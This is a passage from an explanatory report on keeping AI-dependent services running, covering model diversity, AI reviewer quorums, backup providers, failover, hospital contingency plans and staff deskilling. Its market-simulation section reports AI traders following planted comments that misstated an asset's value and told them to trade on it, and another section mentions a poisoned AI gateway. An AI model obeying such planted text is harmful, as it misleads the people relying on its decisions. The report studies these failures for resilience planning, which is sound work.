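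Differences in meaning were a poor guide to shared mistakes once the researchers controlled for writing style. Two models that give different opinions in a sales demonstration may therefore still make the same mistakes. The compression measure needs no answer key, so a buyer could use it to narrow twenty candidates to three before paying a pharmacist to mark their answers. It can't replace that marking, because nobody has shown that it predicts shared mistakes on prescriptions or among AI agents that use tools.

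### Giving reviewers different evidence

A different model helps little if both models work from the same false information. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market for one asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each round, the AI traders could see a signal of the true value and eight comments. When the comments were a mix of ordinary market talk, every order the models placed pushed the price towards the true value.

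The researchers then made all eight comments claim that the signal was 25–30% too high. The share of orders in the right direction fell to 68% for Google's Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error reached five to seven times that in a market of random traders. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so some of the effect came from following instructions as well as from misjudgement. Each market contained only one AI model, so the experiment doesn't show how a mix of models would perform. But the same comments misled models from two companies, and the most capable of the three models did worst.

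He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, compared different models with different evidence more directly, though only in a simulation. Three reviewers vote on whether an action is safe, and two approvals are enough to go ahead. One source of evidence is corrupted. These are the shares of unsafe actions that the reviewers approved:

| Reviewers | Two approvals needed | Three approvals needed |
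|---|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

Separate evidence also made the reviewers disagree in 91% of cases instead of 26% under the two-approval rule. These disagreements would alert staff to a problem with a source.

Most of the result in the table comes from the simulation's assumptions, so it is weaker evidence for separating sources than it looks. The reviewers were simple random processes, and He and Yu set the chance that each would believe a corrupted source. Changing the model's name made no real difference because the simulation gave the name no way to affect the outcome. He and Yu also left out faults that affect every copy of a model, which are the main reason to use different models. They have written 120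 tasks for testing real models. In one, a monitoring tool wrongly reports that nobody is using a database, two other tools show that people are, and the reviewers must decide whether to delete the database.

Their way of counting is useful even without that test. They count the fewest separate faults that could mislead enough reviewers to approve an unsafe action. If two approvals are needed and all three reviewers rely on one record, the number is one. If each reviewer has a separate record, it is two. Adding a fourth and fifth reviewer can't raise the number while two approvals are still enough, because the same faults could still mislead two of the original reviewers. A planner who wants more protection has to separate the sources or require more approvals.

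The sources also need separate origins. A hospital might give one model the scanned referral letter, another the pharmacy's record and a third the family doctor's record. If the pharmacy copied its record from the letter, one misread dose could mislead two of the three models.

Sometimes software can avoid repeating a failure if its input or circumstances change slightly. Littlewood and colleagues describe Tandem computers that ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software. The computers survived 82% of software failures, because many faults appeared only in particular circumstances that didn't arise in both copies. In another experiment, researchers took programs from Knight and Leveson's study and retried failed cases with slightly altered inputs. Depending on the fault, the chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%. The AI equivalent is scanning a letter again or rewording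 a question. This takes almost no effort and might fix a misreading, but it can't correct a dose that the doctor wrote down wrongly.

### A difference in kind: hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters already combine systems that differ much more than two language models do. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them, while an AI model learns from decades of past weather how storms tend to develop. In the 2025 season, the US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's AI model alongside its physics-based models. The AI model predicted the tracks of that year's Atlantic storms well.

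The two methods probably have different weaknesses. An AI model may forecast a storm poorly if it is unlike any in its training data, while a physics-based model has to approximate thunderstorms that are smaller than its grid boxes. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, a storm that is hard for one method need not be hard for the other, so the covariance may be small. But both methods depend on much the same measurements from satellites, aircraft and buoys, so a faulty satellite could cause errors in both. AI models also usually train on reconstructions of past weather that physics-based models helped to produce.

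Forecasters also learn within days where the storm went, so they can count how often both methods were badly wrong and adjust how much they trust each. Most AI users don't get such quick feedback, and a hospital may never find out that two models missed the same allergy.

According to the NRC, European nuclear regulators prefer a simple hardwired backup for a computer-based safety system. The nearest equivalent in a hospital is a conventional program that compares each prescription with a fixed list of maximum doses and dangerous combinations. It would miss many problems that a language model would catch. But it wouldn't share the model's training data or depend on an AI provider, and staff could test it far more thoroughly.

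### When diversity isn't worth it

Critics of diversity have several good arguments, and whether each one applies depends on how an organisation uses the second system.

The second model may be worse than the main one, which is a strong objection to splitting the work between them but a weak objection to keeping the second as a standby. Suppose a hospital checks 400 prescriptions a day, or 146,000 a year, and its main model is wrong on 2% of them and its second model on 5%. If the second model works only when the main one is down, 0.5% of the time, it handles 730 prescriptions a year and makes about 22 more errors than the main model would have. Those extra errors are worth accepting to have a checker during outages. If the hospital splits the work evenly so that both models stay in use, the second handles 73,000 prescriptions a year and makes about 2,190 more errors.

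If both models check every prescription, a weaker second model can't make J higher than an identical copy of the first would, because both still have to be wrong. But it will raise more false alarms. Two correct answers can also look different, such as "20 mg a day" and "10 mg twice a day", and someone has to decide whether the difference matters. Carnegie Mellon University's *Is Design Diversity Essential / Effective / Practical for Critical Systems?* (2024) lists this difficulty of comparing versions consistently as a practical problem. In a majority vote, weaker models can do more direct harm by outvoting the best one, as they did on the Colombian law questions.

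Building and maintaining two systems also costs more than one, though not always twice as much. Littlewood and colleagues note that a team can test two programs against each other, and that the second may not need all the first's functions. In one experiment with commercial programmers, adding a second program masked about 70% of failures. Making the first program as reliable as the pair might have cost more than adding the second, because each remaining fault is harder to find than the last.

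Keeping teams apart can cause errors. The Airbus A320 and Boeing 777 both used more than one type of processor in their flight controls, but only Airbus also used different versions of the software. Boeing decided against this because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which it relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements. Those mistakes would have affected every version. The same objection applies to a hospital whose main risk is unclear instructions. Two contractors who may not talk to each other could both misunderstand which patients count as children, whereas a single team might have noticed the ambiguity.

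A second supplier also gives attackers another way in. If each supplier has an independent 2% chance of a serious compromise in a year, the chance that at least one of two is compromised is almost 4%, while the chance that both are is 0.04%. If either model alone can read every patient's record or change a prescription, adding the second nearly doubles the risk. If a change needs approval from both, an attacker generally has to compromise both, and the risk falls to a fiftieth of what it was with one. A hospital can get some of this benefit by limiting what the standby model can access until it is needed. The calculation also assumes that the suppliers don't share a component, such as the gateway that attackers poisoned in the LiteLLM case.

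Using different models may also slow repair. When thousands of organisations use one model, its provider has many reports to learn from and can fix a defect for everyone in an afternoon. If they use ten models, ten teams must each find and fix their own defects, and some teams may be small and understaffed. This is a strong argument for sharing a model when people notice defects quickly and the provider tests each fix on a few customers first. The argument is much weaker for silent errors, because fast repair doesn't help during the weeks before anyone notices them. A shared update can also spread a new fault just as quickly, as Cloudflare's faulty file did in November 2025.

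The repair argument is also about average harm, which isn't all that matters to a region's planners. Suppose ten hospitals each lose their AI for one day a year. If they all use the same model, they lose it on the same day. With ten unrelated models, the failures usually fall on ten separate days, and each time the other nine hospitals can take the affected hospital's urgent patients. The total number of lost days is the same in both cases, and a hospital that counts only its own lost days would see no reason to choose a different model from its neighbours.

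## Providing backup models and spare capacity

A well-chosen backup system helps only if it works when the main one fails. Someone has to test it beforehand on the organisation's own tasks, and whoever runs it needs enough spare capacity for the extra work when thousands of other customers may be switching to it at the same time.

### Five kinds of backup

The tables below list five backups, starting with the one that shares the most with the failed service. The switching times assume that staff have already set up and tested the backup. Most entries in the tables are judgements rather than measurements.

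| Backup | Switching time | Loss of quality | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version of the same model | Seconds | Usually small | Almost nothing |
| Same model on another cloud | Seconds | Almost none | A second contract and some testing |
| Second provider | Seconds to minutes | Varies by task | Regular testing and any reserved capacity |
| Open-weight model on the organisation's own computers | Seconds if it is running, hours if not | Several months behind the best, more for a small model | Computers and staff all year |
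| Simpler non-AI program | Seconds | Large, because it does only part of the job | Keeping its rules up to date |

| Backup | Unavailable | Silently wrong | Compromised | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | Sometimes | If an update caused the fault | If the attack came later | Rarely |
| Another cloud | Usually | If the fault lies in how one cloud runs the model | Rarely | Rarely |
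| Second provider | Usually | Mostly | Usually | Unless a ban covers both |
| Open-weight model | Yes | Mostly | Usually | Unless a ban covers it |
| Non-AI program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An older version usually runs on the same provider's computers, so it helps in an outage only if the fault is confined to some models. Such faults seem to be common. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents at a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers and found that 96% affected a single endpoint, the address through which customers reach one deployed model. In most of these cases another model on the same platform was probably still working, though the six wider incidents may have done more harm than all the rest combined. In April 2025 a quarter of the incidents took more than about 32 hours to resolve, and in May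 a quarter took more than 49, so a backup may be needed for days.

How much a second cloud helps depends on what usually goes wrong. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), also about Microsoft, names infrastructure as the main cause. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute only 20% of incidents to infrastructure and 60% to the software that runs the models. A second cloud helps when machines in the first one break, but it may use the same software and have the same bug.

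Access to the same model through a second provider can even protect against some silent errors. During the Claude faults of August 2025, Anthropic's own service sent 16% of requests for one model to the wrong kind of server in the worst hour, while the share on Amazon's cloud never exceeded 0.18%.

A simple program, such as one that compares each prescription with a list of maximum doses, covers all four kinds of failure as long as it doesn't rely on the same gateway as the AI. It is also cheap enough to run every day alongside the AI, so nobody has to switch it on in an emergency.

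### Open-weight models as a reserve

Open-weight models are the only AI models in the table that a provider can't switch off. The best of them are now a few months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, gives an average of four months for 2026. The gap also varies by task, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer one for cybersecurity.

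A hospital that was content with the best model on sale in early September could therefore expect roughly the same quality from Kimi in December, at least on the kinds of task the index covers. Avoiding Chinese models means accepting a longer lag, since the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington recently considered a ban and decided against it, but a later government could decide differently.

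Few hospitals could run the best open-weight models themselves. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the compressed size of Kimi K2.6, an earlier model, at 500 gigabytes, so just holding it in memory takes at least three of Nvidia's GB200 chips. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes at the same compression and fits on one good graphics card.

A small model may be enough for a narrow task. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a customer-service software company, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions in 5.3 million chats a month. Verint tested 11 candidates and chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, for most of the work. Its accuracy on two sets of questions was about 6 to 10 percentage points higher than the old model's, and it cost less. But Claude 3 Haiku was two years old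 and had never been Anthropic's strongest model, so this doesn't show that Qwen3-32B could replace a current model. Qwen3-32B also couldn't process files, so Verint needed another model for that.

A local reserve needs upkeep too. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) covers 705 failures that users of open models reported, and finds that the main problems lay in set-up and deployment, not in the models. A machine that has sat unused for months may not start in an emergency. A machine kept only for emergencies is also expensive. If it costs £50,000 a year and the main service is down for 44 hours in that year, each hour of backup costs over £1,100. Giving the machine non-urgent work on ordinary days, such as sorting old records, spreads the cost and shows that it still runs. Staff can pause that work when they need the capacity.

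### Moving prompts and agents to another model

Staff usually adjust their prompts, the written instructions they give a model, until that model follows them well. For simple questions and answers, reusing them with another model seems to do little harm on average. Casey and colleagues tried three ways of rewriting Verint's prompt for one of the new models, and none was clearly better than the original, which transferred "surprisingly well". In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model improved another's puzzle-solving in 31 of 49 pairings and worsened it in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average loss of 1.4% on a test of logical inference.

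Verint had more trouble with the format of the models' answers than with their accuracy. Its software requires every answer in a fixed layout, and two open models from OpenAI couldn't produce it reliably, so Verint rejected them before scoring their answers. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem until Verint added examples to the prompt. An organisation that discovered this problem during an outage could be unable to use any of its backup model's answers, even if the model was competent.

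Agents are harder to move because they depend on a framework, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tests agents on long office tasks in several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92% of them in Claude Code, Anthropic's own framework, but only 70% in OpenAI's Codex. The open-weight model GLM-5.1 scored 78% or 79% in all four frameworks tested. An organisation whose agents run in Codex would therefore have done better with GLM-5.1 as a backup than with Claude, although Claude had the highest score in Claude Code.

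Not every open model is so adaptable. *DCAS* (2026) reports that one model, which its developers had trained further on records from a single framework, fell from 50% to 20% on programming tasks in another. In *MuninAI* (2026), a research assistant was right about 87% of the time with either of two Qwen models and 56% with one of OpenAI's open models. By contrast, *OneDayAgent* (2026) found that one framework worked with models from three companies, though scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.82. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its own model's abilities carry over well between frameworks. A buyer can't tell from a model's general reputation which of these results will apply, and has to test the exact combination of model and framework.

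An organisation that waits until its model is withdrawn may need weeks or months to switch to another. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model the first time, and a couple of weeks once it had a set of tests and a routine. Three months is therefore a cautious estimate for a first move, and probably too long for an organisation that practises.

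### Failover step by step

Failover means switching work from a failed system to a standby. For an AI service it has five steps:

1. Detect the failure. Send a test request every minute, and count how many real requests fail or take too long. Decide in advance what triggers a switch, such as a fifth of requests failing for two minutes.
2. Stop retrying. A circuit breaker, a piece of software named after the electrical device, blocks requests to the failed service and lets one through occasionally to see whether it has recovered.
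3. Switch the most urgent work first, and send the backup the full history of each conversation or task. If an agent was placing an order when the model failed, check whether the order went through before the backup places it again.
4. Check the output. Give the backup a few tasks with known answers, and reject replies in the wrong format.
5. Switch back gradually. Wait until the main service has worked for half an hour, return a tenth of the work, and move the rest over the next hour. Keep a record of everything the backup handled.

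Customers need their own tests for the first step because providers miss some failures. Microsoft's automatic monitoring caught only 74% of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied.

Switching to a backup model can be quick. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated 750 failures in which a conversation moved from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one, with 100 conversations running at once. In the last batch of tests, half the answers arrived within 4.5 seconds and 95% within 17.6 seconds. The backup retained a fact from the start of the conversation in 744 of the 750 cases. Switching would probably take longer in a real outage, because the backup in these tests was healthy and had few extra customers.

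Pandey and Singh work for a company that sells gateways, and one of their comparisons overstates the advantage of its method. They report that ordinary failover preserved the conversation in none of the 750 cases, but they had programmed the ordinary system to delete everything except the last message. They write that existing gateways forward the same request to the next provider, and that request normally includes the conversation history.

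They report that an early version worked with five conversations at once, but with 100 it preserved the right history only 28% of the time, because the test software had mixed up the conversations. Every reply was still marked as successful. In a hospital, the same bug could put one patient's details into another's answer, and a test with five users would not reveal it.

A provider's failure can also cause a gateway to fail. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a bug in LiteLLM, a gateway that counts the requests in progress to enforce a limit. When a provider failed, LiteLLM sometimes didn't subtract the failed request from the count. The count gradually rose to the limit, and the gateway then refused all new requests even though none were in progress.

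Agents may be hours into a task when their model fails. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) ran 58,000 programming tasks, most of which switched models part-way. With Anthropic's models, the stronger one alone solved 76% of tasks and the weaker one 55%. When the stronger model started and the weaker one finished, they solved 66%, which kept half the stronger model's advantage. With OpenAI's models, the same switch kept 79% of the advantage. Deleting the record of the first model's work, but keeping its edits to the files, reduced the share kept to 28% for Anthropic's models and 53% for OpenAI's, so the backup should receive the record.

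Switching back to the stronger model mid-task worked badly. It recovered only 47% of its advantage over the weaker model with Anthropic's models and 36% with OpenAI's, apparently because it continued from the weaker model's mistakes. For Anthropic's models, restarting would have solved more tasks and cost $0.90 each instead of $1.61. It is therefore sensible to let the backup finish the task or to restart it when the main service returns. Ganz and colleagues only tested switches between models from the same company, and switching between companies could cost more.

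### When everyone switches at once

A customer can prepare a backup correctly and still find that the backup provider has no room for its work. Suppose three providers carry 50, 30 and 20 units of load, and each uses 80% of its capacity. Their capacities are then 62.5, 37.5 and 25 units. If the largest provider fails, the other two have 7.5 and 5 units to spare, which is enough for only a quarter of the 50 units that need to move.

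| Provider that fails | Load to move | Spare capacity elsewhere | Share that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 50 | 12.5 | 25% |
| Middle | 30 | 17.5 | 58% |
| Smallest | 20 | 20 | 100% |

If all providers use the same fraction of their capacity, the survivors can absorb one provider's failure only if that fraction is no more than 1 − s, where s is the failed provider's share of the total load. The others can fully back up a provider with half the market only if they normally use no more than half their capacity. With ten equal providers, each could use up to 90%.

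The result also depends heavily on the assumed 80%. At 95%, the two smaller providers would have room for only about 5% of the lost work. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI models was growing about 3.4-fold a year while demand was growing about tenfold, though it called these estimates highly uncertain. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* has since reported that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If demand still grows faster than that, providers will have little reason to leave computers idle.

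Moving a failed provider's customers to other providers can harm people who never used the failed one. The two surviving providers have 62.5 units of capacity for 100 units of work, so if they refuse requests at random, their original customers have more than a third of their requests refused. Retries make this worse. If software resends each refused request up to three times, the surviving providers receive about 287 units of requests and can still answer only 62.5.

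Pandey and Singh saw a small version of this. They switched 100 conversations at once to a free Google service that accepted 15 requests a minute. Their system retried all the refused requests at the same time, every two seconds, until it crashed. In another test, with a simulated provider, a momentary error caused 25% of requests to fail permanently.

Pandey and Singh recommend that each client wait about one second before retrying, then two, four and so on up to 30, with a random fraction of a second added so that clients don't all retry at once. They call this sufficient, but waiting doesn't add capacity. At 15 requests a minute, 100 requests still take nearly seven minutes, and they left the Google service out of their final results. A million customers who lost the same provider at the same moment would also need random delays spread over minutes, because a delay of up to one second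 would do little to separate their retries.

A hospital should ask its backup provider for a higher limit before it needs one. A limit of 15 requests a minute allows 21,600 a day, which is ample for 400 prescriptions but too low for 100 phone calls that switch to the backup in the same second. Some cloud companies also sell reserved capacity, which costs money every day but stays available however much other customers use.

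### Holding a reserve for the largest loss

Power grid operators face the same problem, and they usually keep enough reserve to replace the largest single generator or import cable that could fail. Under this rule, the two smaller AI providers would have to hold 50 units of spare capacity instead of 12.5. The extra 37.5 units would increase the three providers' combined capacity by 30%.

A grid operator buys this reserve and spreads the cost over everyone who uses electricity. AI has no such operator, so the smaller providers would be paying for computers that earn money only when a competitor fails. They might not have to leave these computers idle, though, because AI companies train new models on similar chips, and training can stop for a day without hurting any customer. A provider that had practised switching chips from training to serving customers could treat part of its training capacity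 as a reserve, much as some factories are paid to switch off when the grid is short of power.

The rule also assumes that only one thing fails at a time. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike, Britain lost a large wind farm, a gas power station and many small generators at almost the same time. The combined loss was nearly twice the reserve, and automatic equipment cut off about a million customers to save the rest of the grid. The equipment disconnected whole districts, including one that contained Newcastle Airport.

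### Who goes first

If a tenth of AI work is urgent, the three providers' customers have 10 units of urgent work. The two providers still running have 62.5 units of capacity, which is plenty for that work if somebody can identify it and put it first. These providers could also move everyone else to smaller models. If the smaller models needed a quarter of the computing, all 50 units of displaced work would fit into the 12.5 spare units.

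Telephone networks have long given some calls priority. In the United States, officials and emergency workers can enrol in a government scheme that moves their calls ahead of others when the network is busy. They have to enrol beforehand, because nobody can check thousands of credentials during an emergency.

The authority to use such a scheme matters as much as the technology, as Britain's experience shows. After the London bombings of 7 July 2005, the City of London Police had one mobile network restrict calls near Aldgate to phones registered in advance, even though the group commanding the wider response had decided against this. The group had decided this partly because it wasn't sure that the right people were carrying those phones.

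AI providers already set priorities, mostly on commercial grounds. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic, when short of capacity, stopped subscribers from using their subscriptions with OpenClaw, an outside agent tool. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said the company was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API". Microsoft gives some high-priority customers separate endpoints, according to Ranganathan and colleagues. These are reasonable business decisions, but they could leave essential services with lower priority, because a small ambulance service may pay less than an advertising agency.

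Providers are poorly placed to decide alone which requests should get priority, because a prescription check and a request for a recipe may reach them through the same software company's account. Customers know which of their requests are urgent, but they have an incentive to say that all of them are. A government or sector regulator could give each essential service a fixed allowance of priority requests, perhaps 5% of its normal volume. A hospital would then have to decide in advance which requests mattered most, and the provider would only have to check that the hospital stayed within its allowance.

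National governments would still have to agree on whose hospitals go first. The Defense Production Act already lets the US government require companies to put orders it considers necessary for national defence ahead of other work. If a crisis affected both countries, a British hospital with priority under a British scheme could be placed behind American users of the same American provider. The hospital would avoid that queue if it used a small model running on its own computers.

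## Running essential services without AI

A hospital's backup model may fail along with the main one, or the backup's provider may have capacity for only a fraction of the work. Staff then have to do the rest by hand or leave it undone. Graceful degradation means losing functions in a planned order, so that the most important ones last longest. American reactors similarly keep manual controls for their most critical safety functions.

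### Deciding what to give up

Planners first set a minimum acceptable service for each function, the least it can deliver without people coming to harm. This minimum needs an amount, a time limit and a duration, like the earlier target for checking urgent prescriptions over three days. Planners then rank the functions by how soon harm would begin if each one stopped. Complaints are a poor guide to this ranking, because staff may complain most about losing a tool that only saves them typing.

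Each function also needs a trigger, a condition under which staff drop to the minimum without waiting for a manager. Suppose an urgent drug can wait an hour, and it takes 20 minutes to bring pharmacists back from the wards. The hospital then has to decide within 40 minutes of losing the AI. If the trigger is a ten-minute outage, that leaves half an hour to absorb delays.

Here is a plan for the imaginary hospital whose three AI services were traced earlier, now with backup models:

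| Function | Minimum acceptable service | Trigger (main model and backup both down) | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone advice | Callers with symptoms reach a nurse within 15 minutes | 2 minutes | Nurses answer, and a recording asks everyone else to ring next week |
| Prescription checks | The urgent half, within ten minutes each | 10 minutes | Pharmacists check by hand, and a fixed-rule program screens the rest |
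| Discharge letters | Each patient leaves with a drug list and a follow-up date | 2 hours | Doctors fill in a one-page form |

The hospital should base these triggers on its own test requests, because disruptions somewhere in the AI industry are too common to be a useful signal. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry of AI outages, covers 17 companies that make foundation models. Between January 2025 and mid-October 2026, at least one of them had a disruption affecting developers in 2,215 of 15,600 hours, or about one hour in seven.

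A payments firm must approve or refuse each payment even when its fraud checker is down. Approving them all would make theft easier, but refusing them all would leave customers unable to buy petrol. The firm could limit the loss on each payment by approving only those up to £50, but it has to agree that limit before the outage.

### The first hour, day and week

Suppose a hospital handles 400 prescriptions a day. Normally the AI flags 60 of them, and pharmacists spend five minutes on each, or five hours in total. Three pharmacists work eight hours each, so they have 24 hours between them and spend the other 19 on the wards.

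In the first hour, nurses take over the telephones and the duty pharmacist calls the other pharmacists back from the wards. Somebody rings the neighbouring hospitals to ask whether they have lost the same model, since that determines whether they can help. Staff also start a written list of every decision they make without AI, because they will need it when the AI returns.

By the end of the first day, the pharmacists' limited hours matter more. Checking all 400 prescriptions by hand would take 33 hours, more than they have. Checking only the 200 urgent ones takes about 17 hours and leaves 7 for the sickest patients on the wards. The fixed-rule program screens the other 200, and the hospital postpones some planned operations to reduce the number of new prescriptions.

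The ranking may change on the second day. Discharge letters were the least urgent function in the first hour, but patients waiting for paperwork occupy beds. If doctors fall behind with the one-page forms, the emergency department will have nowhere to send new patients. Planners should rank the functions separately for an hour, a day and a week.

After three days the hospital reaches the limit of its plan. It would need 40 pharmacist-hours a day, or five pharmacists instead of three, to check every prescription by hand and keep the 7 hours of ward work. It could borrow two pharmacists from neighbouring hospitals that still have their AI, but if those hospitals have lost it too, it will have to admit fewer patients. Unfinished letters will also pile up. At 80 a day and ten minutes each, a week's worth would take 93 hours to complete, so the hospital may decide to write full letters only for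 complicated cases.

### Agents that stop half-way

An AI agent that fails partway through a task can leave things worse than if it had never started. Suppose an agent is switching a patient from one blood thinner to another. It cancels the old drug, and the model goes down before it orders the new one. The patient now gets neither, and the record shows an ordinary cancellation that nobody has reason to question. Ordering the new drug first would be no safer, because the patient might then get both.

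A safe stopping point is a moment at which the agent can halt and leave the task in a state that is harmless and that staff can understand without knowing its plan. To create these points:

1. List the steps in the task and mark every step that changes something outside the agent's own notes.
2. Join any changes that are dangerous separately. The agent can draft both drug orders, for example, and a conventional program can then submit them together or not at all.
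3. Have the agent record each change before it makes it and the result afterwards, in a place that staff can read without AI.
4. Set a time limit. If the agent reports nothing for five minutes, a conventional program removes its access and gives the task to a named person.

The time limit has to run on separate software, because a model that has stopped can't report that it has stopped. Removing the agent's access also prevents it from resuming hours later and repeating work that someone has finished by hand. If a task can't be safely interrupted for a long stretch, the hospital should start it only when someone is available to take over.

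### When the staff have gone

The imaginary hospital still employed enough pharmacists to check half its prescriptions. An organisation that has cut staff because of AI may be unable to do even half its work without it. Breast screening is a good example because a large Swedish trial measured how much work AI saved.

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, AI sorted the images by risk, so that one radiologist read most of the low-risk ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the reduction in reading work as 44.3% in the interim results and 44.2% in the full trial. If a clinic needed 100 readings before, it now needs about 56. Suppose it cut its reading staff by the same proportion. If it then lost the AI, the remaining staff would face 100 readings with the capacity for 56, so each would have

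100 / 56 ≈ 1.8

times as much reading as before the outage.

The clinic could cope for a short time by reading every mammogram once. That takes 50 readings, which would leave the remaining staff enough time to give about one woman in nine a second reading. The clinic would miss some cancers that a second radiologist would have caught. It could instead insist on reading each mammogram twice and leave the rest for later. After three days it would have 1.3 days' worth of mammograms unread, and because it had cut its staff to match the AI, it would have no spare time to catch up. With 10% overtime, clearing the backlog would take about 13 days.

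The figure of 1.8 applies only to reading. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) found that reading screening mammograms took up 9% of radiologists' time at Norway's breast centres, or 6.5 of 70.7 full-time posts. If AI replaced one of the two readers and the centres cut 3.3 posts, losing the AI would add about 5% to the total work of the remaining radiologists. A centre whose radiologists do many jobs could therefore cope by postponing some of their other work, but a company that only read mammograms would have no other work to postpone.

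Hospitals that save radiologists' time with AI might not cut any posts. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening and that breast radiologists are in short supply, so regions may give the saved hours to other patients. They would still find it hard to move those hours back to screening in an outage.

### Do people lose the skill?

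The staffing calculation assumes that radiologists can still read mammograms as well as they did before they used AI. The best-known evidence against this assumption comes from colonoscopy, in which endoscopists use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of examinations on days when the AI was off, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers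 suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when working without AI.

The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, because Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme and the centres used the free time to see more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that this heavier workload could explain the drop, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that some differences between the patients probably remain after the statistical adjustment, and that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

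One result in the study supports the critics. With AI, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. The difference could be chance, but AI normally raises detection in trials, so the lower rate may be a sign that the patients or working conditions had changed.

A newer trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the percentages below are comparable only within each country:

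| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last, after adjustment for differences between patients. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. AI also hadn't improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much.

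Pedersen and colleagues suggest a possible reason the studies differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may disappear once people get used to working without AI. An outage is more like the Polish case, because staff will have been using AI until the day before. A planner could reasonably assume some loss of skill in the first days and less after a few weeks.

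In other work, people seem to keep what the AI taught them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that when the assistant went down, agents who had used it still did better than those who never had. They had probably learned good answers by seeing the same suggestions many times. Spotting a faint growth on a moving image depends more on attention, which is harder to build up in advance.

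### How pilots stay in practice

Airlines have dealt with this problem for longer. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of an aircraft that could still fly. All 228 people on board died. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow. US rules now also require simulator training in stalls, unreliable speed readings, and manual departures and arrivals. Airline pilots must make three take-offs and landings every 90 days to keep carrying passengers, and examiners test them regularly.

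Staff who take over from an AI need more than manual skill. In a 2014 study, NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and three colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised, but they had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Similarly, the hospital's pharmacists would have to decide which of 400 prescriptions need a closer look, because the AI normally picks out the 60 for them.

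The Polish centres already had regular days without AI, which are the obvious practice to copy. After AI arrived, 47% of examinations still took place without it. If AI did cause the drop in detection, this much unassisted practice didn't prevent it. Pilots also have an examiner assess their performance, and a clinic could do something similar by telling each doctor their unassisted detection rate.

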